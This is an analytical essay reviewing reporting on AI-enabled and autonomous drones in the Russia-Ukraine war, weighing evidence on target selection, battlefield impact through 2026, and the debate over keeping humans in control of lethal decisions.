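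Recognition software had improved and could now pick out military equipment at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and at 2 kilometres in good conditions. In the practice CSIS described, a person still chose which target to attack and could override the machine. Few drones had such software. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year.

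Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached a similar conclusion from more than a dozen interviews with developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts. Each ability, such as navigation or object recognition, was available separately, but no weapon combined them all without a pilot.

Bondar also found that Ukrainians often say "autonomous" when they mean only that a machine has no crew, or that it has a basic function such as automatic navigation. Tucker sometimes uses the word loosely too. In the article that quoted Aloian, he wrote that Ukraine was more willing than Russia or its Western backers to rebuild its forces around "autonomous warfare", but his examples were machines that people controlled fully or in part.

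### Russia's Lancet and V2U

Tucker discussed the latest changes in drone technology with Samuel Bendett in a podcast episode that Defense One (2025) released on 10 September. The published summary contains no claim about drones choosing their own targets. Bendett told Scott Douglas Jacobsen in an interview for International Policy Digest that early forms of AI-enabled autonomy were in use but adapted poorly to fast-changing conditions.

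The Lancet, a Russian one-way attack drone, fits that description. In a June 2025 survey, the Institute for the Study of War counted the Lancet-3 among drones with machine vision and found that such drones could not tell targets apart on their own. A Lancet that follows a vehicle an operator has marked has the same level of autonomy as an FPV drone with a TFL-1.

The V2U, a small Russian attack drone that appeared at the front in spring 2025, is a harder case. According to Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons*, it is about 1.2 metres across, flies for up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour and carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead that can wreck a vehicle. Ukrainian and allied analysts had taken apart crashed V2Us and found many Chinese, Japanese and American components.

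In May 2025, Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare* quoted the Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov on what seems to be the same aircraft. He said groups of two to six had appeared several times, which suggested they worked as a swarm. He also said the drone could detect and dodge air defences. But he thought Russia was probably still testing it, and it was much less common than the Lancet.

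Bondar (2026) makes the most detailed case for the V2U's autonomy in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which CSIS published 13 months after the earlier study. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no communication parts that would let an operator control the drones. Bondar also cited the drones' behaviour at the front, where they flew through jamming, selected targets independently and coordinated using markings visible to other V2Us. She concluded that the V2U marked a shift towards fully autonomous systems.

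The missing radio is strong evidence that nobody steers the drone or can call it back, but weaker evidence about who chooses the target. A crew could load a location or a picture of a particular target before launch, as Ukrainian crews do with long-range drones that match the ground below to stored images. The claim that the V2U selects its own targets therefore depends more on how it behaved, and a Ukrainian observer who sees a drone dive at a truck cannot see what instructions it carried. But if V2Us regularly hit vehicles that were not there at launch, the crew's instructions would have had to be general, such as "attack any truck on this road", and the software would have chosen the truck.

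Even with that doubt, the V2U probably comes closer to full autonomy than anything Tucker described in detail. It also makes CSIS's 2025 conclusion look dated as a description of Russian drones. One advantage of this evidence over most claims about AI weapons is that it comes from Ukraine's examination of wreckage rather than the manufacturer's advertising.

### The reports of 2026

Several reports in 2026 described Ukrainian drones that hunted or killed by themselves. In January, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) summarised a New York Times report on drones that fly, hunt and strike with "little human control". The summary's clearest example was terminal guidance, with drones sometimes completing the final seconds of an attack on their own.

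In May, Axe (2026) wrote in *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* that a Ukrainian corps was sending out so many Hornet drones that they sometimes crossed paths. The Hornets, which have a wingspan of about 1.8 metres, were "autonomously" hunting Russian supply trucks as far as 160 kilometres behind the front. "Autonomously" could mean that the software searched a road and picked a truck, or that a person watching the video picked the truck and the software guided the drone to it. The early Ukrainian technology that Axe described worked the second way. A developer at Twist Robotics, which tested its targeting software in 2023, said the system guided the drone after the target was locked. However, a steady video link is hard to keep at such distances, so makers have good reason to let software do more of the searching.

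The boldest claim, which emerged on 10 June, came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said Ukraine had tested a group of ten drones with a "Terminator mode" in about mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town in the east. In August, Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, gave details in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). He wrote that the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers, with no person involved in the final decision.

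If this happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, people decided to launch the drones and switch on the mode, while the software found and chose the soldiers. That would be a fully autonomous weapon by any common definition, including the Pentagon's, and Ukraine would have used it months before CSIS reported that none existed on the battlefield. This is possible, because the people CSIS interviewed had little reason to disclose a secret test. Still, one trial with ten drones would not show that such weapons were in regular use.

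The evidence for the trial is thin. Kokhanovskyy works in the industry, and Kyiv has not confirmed the account. Mako pointed out that drones flying without a link may leave no operator logs or video, which would make such an attack hard to check. The testers would have needed another drone overhead or some other witness to know that the drones had killed anyone, and Mako cites no such record.

He also writes that Ukraine bans the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. That seems to conflict with the interceptors Varenikova described and with the TFL-1, which use AI for that stage. Ukraine may have a narrower rule against letting AI choose the target.

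People still choose the target with the TFL-1. In October, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) described a test outside Kyiv in which the pilot picked out a moving car before letting go of the control stick, much as in the earlier demonstrations. The module's software, trained on hours of combat footage, can recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, but the head of The Fourth Law's test team said humans select the target.

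Azhnyuk, the company's founder, has said that this kind of technology can be used to choose a target autonomously, as well as to navigate or fly towards one. Once a drone can recognise a tank and steer itself into it, letting it pick the tank may take only a software change, which an outsider could not see by looking at the drone. Azhnyuk told NPR that his drones were no more likely to rebel than a warehouse full of artillery shells, but rebellion is not the main risk with these weapons. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

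## What did his reporting say the war shows about future weapons?

By mid-2026, Tucker was writing less about the capabilities of individual machines and more about their effect on the war. His Defense One article with the TFL-1 claim and Aloian's forecast came from GLOBSEC, a security conference in Prague. He reported that a small but growing number of European officials and analysts thought Ukraine might be on a path to victory. Tucker himself wrote that the core reason was Ukraine's "fierce focus on AI and robotics".

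### The argument from Prague

Tucker's argument starts with Russia's advantage in manpower. Russia has drawn hundreds of thousands of men into its army with signing bonuses and insurance payouts, a system the expatriate economist Vladislav Inozemtsev calls "deathonomics". Tucker wrote that this advantage disappears if drones kill soldiers faster than Russia can replace them at the front, and that analysts at the Institute for the Study of War believed this was now happening. In the passage he quoted, the analysts made the narrower claim that drone strikes were limiting Russia's ability to move men to the front and supply them there, which is a transport problem as well as a matter of deaths. They also thought Vladimir Putin now had to persuade a tired public to accept involuntary mobilisation.

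The available figures are too close to show whether Russia is losing soldiers faster than it recruits them. In *Ukraine has changed the math of the war* (2026), Mykola Bielieskov, an analyst at a research institute under Ukraine's president, put Russian losses at 30,000 to 33,000 killed and wounded a month. Two US National Guard officers wrote in 2025 that Russia was recruiting 30,000 soldiers a month, according to Russia Matters' *Has the Russian-Ukraine War Reached a Turning Point Favoring Ukraine?*, an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center. Some of the wounded return to duty, so on these figures Russia could be keeping its troop numbers roughly steady, unless recruitment has fallen since.

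Tucker judged that strikes deep inside Russia gave Kyiv leverage over Moscow's oil revenues, whatever the White House did about sanctions. In April, Ma (2026) reported in *New drones are giving Ukraine a battlefield advantage* that drones were ravaging Russia's oil industry, and by June there were fuel shortages across the country. But the strikes had not yet made the war unaffordable. Russia Matters found that forecasters still expected the Russian economy to grow by 0.4 to 1.1 per cent in 2026, and that the budget deficit was a manageable 2.6 per cent of GDP.

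Tucker also wrote that Ukraine's drones and ground robots could hold territory and even retake it. Aloian told him that troops had begun more than a year earlier to develop attacks combining air and ground robots, and that Ukraine was now introducing them on a massive scale. In February, *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) described a front line increasingly held by machines because Russia had so many more men.

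The last step in Tucker's argument is his own judgement that Ukraine was more ready than Russia or the West to reorganise its doctrine, purchasing and supply around autonomous warfare. Aloian told him that Ukrainian industry could now provide parts, training and modifications as well as drones. But Tucker gave no example of Russian reluctance, and this step has the least evidence behind it. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, draws a different contrast in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*. He describes hundreds of competing firms on the Ukrainian side and a centralised, state-led effort on the Russian side, with each country ahead in some areas.

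Tucker opened with a recent Russian barrage of drones and missiles, about 90 per cent of which Ukraine intercepted. Drones far outnumber missiles in such attacks, so the overall rate can be high even when the rate against ballistic missiles is poor. Ukraine struggles to stop ballistic missiles without American Patriot interceptors.

Tucker wrote that Kyiv still depended on aid and imported weapons, and that President Zelenskyy wanted Washington to supply Patriot missiles faster. He reported that Ukrainian officials and other observers had begun to worry that foreign backers would think the war was already won. As recently as March, the US director of national intelligence had testified that Russia had the upper hand. Aloian told Tucker that an end to the fighting would count as victory only if it left Russia too weak to rearm.

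### Was the robot war already won?

On 8 July 2026, Defense One released Tucker's short documentary *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, which features analysts, entrepreneurs, European experts and NATO military officials. Its summary describes Ukraine combining air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming to recapture territory while risking fewer people, and leaving Putin with "dwindling military options".

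The title makes a stronger claim than that summary does, and a stronger one than the evidence supported in July. Russia was still attacking, and the two main sources of data on territory disagreed about whether it was losing ground. The table shows net Russian gains, which Russia Matters calculated using data from DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front from open sources.

| Period | Net Russian gain | Average per day |
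|---|---|---|
| 14 July to 31 December 2025 | 2,164 sq km | 12.7 sq km |
| 1 January to 20 June 2026 | 734 sq km | 4.3 sq km |
| 1 May to 20 June 2026 only | 65 sq km | 1.3 sq km |

By these figures, the Russian advance had become very slow but had not reversed. The Institute for the Study of War, which had recently changed its method to discount some Russian claims, instead showed Russia losing ground overall from March to May. Russia Matters concluded that the war had not reached a turning point in Ukraine's favour.

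The title's claim was doubtful even if it meant only that Ukraine had won the technological contest, rather than the war. In Palikot and Sobotta's *Russia is not keeping up* (2026), an interview published twelve days after the documentary, Bielieskov thought Ukraine was ahead in several important areas, particularly in using drones for air defence, but said it was "still too early to declare success". Such leads can also be brief. In December 2025, seven months before the documentary, Kirichenko's *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (2025) had put Russia ahead.

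### How much of the change came from autonomy?

Tucker credited AI and robotics together, but the case for robotics is much stronger than the case for AI. Zagorodnyuk writes that drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's forces and cause more than 80 per cent of enemy casualties. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, the former Pentagon officials Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn put drones' share of casualties in the frontline zone at 75 to 85 per cent. But they add that drones have dominated that zone for years, so frontline drones alone cannot explain why 2026 went better for Ukraine than 2025.

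In their account, the new development in the spring was the scale of precise strikes 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front. Ukrainian drones hit radars and jammers, which made it easier for other drones to reach supply routes and command posts. Some roads that Russian forces had used since 2022 became impassable. In *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot*, Kofman, Massicot and Evans (2026) also credit drones at all ranges with changing the war's momentum, but ask whether the advantage can last.

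Many of these strikes don't require an autonomous drone. Bielieskov told Palikot and Sobotta that Starlink lets operators adjust a drone's path in real time and is cheap and highly resistant to electronic warfare. In February 2026, shortly before the Russian advance slowed most sharply, Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink on long-range drones, cutting off much of Russia's access while keeping its own. That could explain part of the change without any improvement in AI. Starlink can't explain the attacks on Russian refineries, because Ukraine isn't allowed to use it to guide drones over Russia. Those drones rely mainly on GPS and on motion sensors that track their position, according to Bielieskov.

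Autonomy still helped against jamming, and Horowitz and colleagues consider it vital for that purpose. Zagorodnyuk calls its role growing but "still uneven". None of these analysts estimates how many successful strikes depended on software, so autonomy's share of the improvement is unknown. It was probably smaller than the share due to the number of drones. Horowitz emphasized numbers when he told Sierra, in *Autonomous Ukraine*, that the war had revealed an "era of mass", with millions of drones in the air.

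Those numbers depend on factories and foreign funding. Ukraine built about 4 million drones and other robotic systems in 2025. In June 2026, the European Union was finalising a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, including €6 billion for drones. Bielieskov's September article describes Europe as key to Ukraine's survival because the United States, which had supplied $34 billion to $35 billion in arms from 2022 to 2024, had stopped giving direct support.

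The best evidence for Tucker's claim about robots retaking land appeared after his documentary. In late September, Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, the formation behind the 45-day ground robot, announced Operation Vivaldi, a counter-offensive it had begun in May. Axe (2026) reports in *Silence, Delusion and Robots* that the corps had retaken at least 176 square kilometres near Lyman and undone 18 months of Russian progress towards the city of Sloviansk. That area is about a quarter of the Russian gains DeepState recorded in the first half of the year. The corps had kept most of its footage secret, so open-source maps may have missed some of its progress at the time.

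The corps sent robots in first. Some raked up mines. Old armoured carriers, fitted with remote control and packed with anti-tank mines, drove into Russian fortifications and exploded. At night, large bomber drones set down small wheeled robots beside Russian bunkers, and operators drove the robots inside and detonated them. This fits Tucker's description of robots retaking ground at less risk to soldiers, but it relied little on autonomy.

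Axe also credits secrecy and a Russian mistake. Russian commanders tend to hide lost ground from their superiors, and without Ukrainian videos to contradict them, they could keep doing so while Moscow sent no serious reinforcements. Their troops had also pushed too far forward and left their flanks exposed. Some of Russia's difficulties predated the robots. Re: Russia (2025), a September analysis, argued that Putin had failed to build an army strong enough for a lasting advantage and that the state of the economy made it unlikely he would.

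### Why Bielieskov thinks it is not enough

Bielieskov largely shares Tucker's view of the technology. He said Ukraine could not have slowed Russia with artillery, HIMARS rockets and conventional air defence alone. In 2024, Ukraine lost about 3,600 square kilometres, and Donald Trump's election put American aid in doubt. Bielieskov's September article describes how far Ukraine's position had improved since then, but the article's full title ends "Why that is not enough to win".

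He explains his reasons most clearly in the July interview. Drones can slow an advance, but they don't solve Ukraine's shortage of soldiers, and even its most admired brigades cannot find enough volunteers. Russian glide bombs remain extremely hard to stop. The drone campaign also works better in the south, where Russia depends on a few roads that Ukraine can watch and attack, than in Donetsk, where Russia can reroute supplies through a dense network of roads and railways.

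He also warned that Ukraine was benefiting because Russia had not yet adapted. When he spoke, the government was removing Mykhailo Fedorov after only six months as defence minister. Fedorov had expanded purchases of medium-range strike drones, and his replacement would be the country's third defence minister in a year. If Ukraine's main strength is how quickly it adapts, as Tucker argued, that turnover directly threatens it.

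Bielieskov defines success as a political settlement, which battlefield gains only help to bring about. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that better drones will change the chances of a settlement while Putin refuses to negotiate. Bielieskov also works for Come Back Alive, a charity that supports the Ukrainian military, so he has an interest in keeping foreign donors from relaxing. Still, the slow Russian gains in Donetsk support his caution.

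### What other armies could learn

Serhii Kupriienko is chief executive of Swarmer, which Tucker called one of Ukraine's top drone makers. At the Prague conference, he told European officials to worry less about what Russia's Shaheds had done to Ukraine than about how quickly a middling military had learned to inflict precise, devastating damage at long range. He said Ukraine was still 10 or 20 years behind in fields such as satellite imagery but had made progress that seemed out of reach two years earlier, and that others could do the same.

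His company also benefits if governments agree with what he told the audience: "The answer is always AI solutions." But cheap precision weapons have already spread beyond Ukraine. Iran's drones have troubled American and Gulf forces, according to Zagorodnyuk. When 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, intercepting them cost far more than the drones did.

The speed of Ukraine's progress will be harder to copy. Its engineers had European money, American intelligence, Starlink and daily feedback from a war for national survival. A middling country without such help could probably buy or build long-range drones within a few years, but it might struggle to keep improving them as an enemy adapted.

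Six months earlier, Tucker's Defense One article *Ukraine is helping the US catch up with modern warfare* (2025) had examined how well the United States was learning from the war. His main example was LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone modelled on Shahed wreckage recovered in Ukraine. US Central Command had deployed a squadron and was testing more. A foreign intelligence official told him that several had veered off course, exploded at launch or failed to take off. The command would not confirm this and said such reports were not typical of the programme. Another of its officials argued that cheap testing was meant to produce crashes, so that engineers could learn from them without losing an expensive aircraft.

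American soldiers were also studying Ukraine's interceptor drones and its use of 3D printing near the front. At an army counter-drone event in Germany, one military leader told Tucker that he had his soldiers study Ukrainian methods as a "homework assignment" and then teach them to the unit. Brigadier General Curtis King said that three or four years earlier he might not have believed any country could launch 500 to 600 one-way attack drones in a day.

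American drones were vulnerable to jamming. The United States lacks ranges where engineers can test drones against electronic warfare as strong as Russia's, partly because such tests would disrupt mobile phones. An August 2025 Pentagon experiment in Indiana used no jamming. A former Ukrainian military official who now helps Kyiv buy drones told Tucker that most American models had performed worse in Ukraine over the past year. Tucker did not name most of these sources, and several wanted closer cooperation with Kyiv, but later figures support their general account of a slow start. Horowitz and colleagues report that by June 2026, American manufacturers had shipped fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones the Pentagon had ordered through its main programme for cheap drones.

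Breaking Defense's *Everyone is learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine’s drone war* (2026), an opinion piece by Kathleen McInnis and Ollie Shepers, argues that buying drones would not be enough. They think Ukraine's real advantage is a system that takes soldiers' complaints to engineers and returns an improved machine within weeks. Although their company brings Ukrainian technology to American buyers, they warn against treating the drones themselves as the answer. They also reject full autonomy as the goal.

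### The case for autonomy and the case for human control

Armies have strong reasons besides jamming to give software more to do. A country short of soldiers cannot easily train a skilled pilot for every drone, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that acts without it. People also struggle to keep up with the amount of information. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 71 an hour around the clock. If a person had to check each one properly, many targets would move before anyone reached them.

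In September, Amy McAuliffe (2026), a weapons-technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, warned in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that those battlefield pressures could completely displace human decisions about using proportionate force, sparing non-combatants and limiting collateral damage. She does not think fully autonomous drones dominate the battlefield yet, but considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them could be operating on one within a few years. Unconfirmed reports of autonomous killings near Chasiv Yar have already prompted discussion in Small Wars Journal of how far Washington should go in handing such decisions to machines.

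Her concern is hard to dismiss because supervision is hardest in the conditions where autonomy is most useful. Once jamming cuts the link to a drone, nobody can call it off if a civilian steps into view. When software finds targets faster than people can assess them, a commander who insists on careful approval gives up much of the speed that justified buying the software.

Armies do have their own reasons to keep people involved. An interviewee told GZERO Media that Ukrainian software once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the mistake convinced those involved that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. McInnis and Shepers write that fully autonomous systems have trouble telling friendly drones from hostile ones, and that soldiers will not use weapons they don't trust.

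This restraint may not last, because it rests largely on the fear of hitting one's own side. Better recognition software, or a signal that identifies friendly troops, would weaken that fear. Either would do much less to protect a family sheltering beside a Russian truck, because even if software recognises the truck perfectly, somebody still has to decide whether destroying it is worth the risk to the family.
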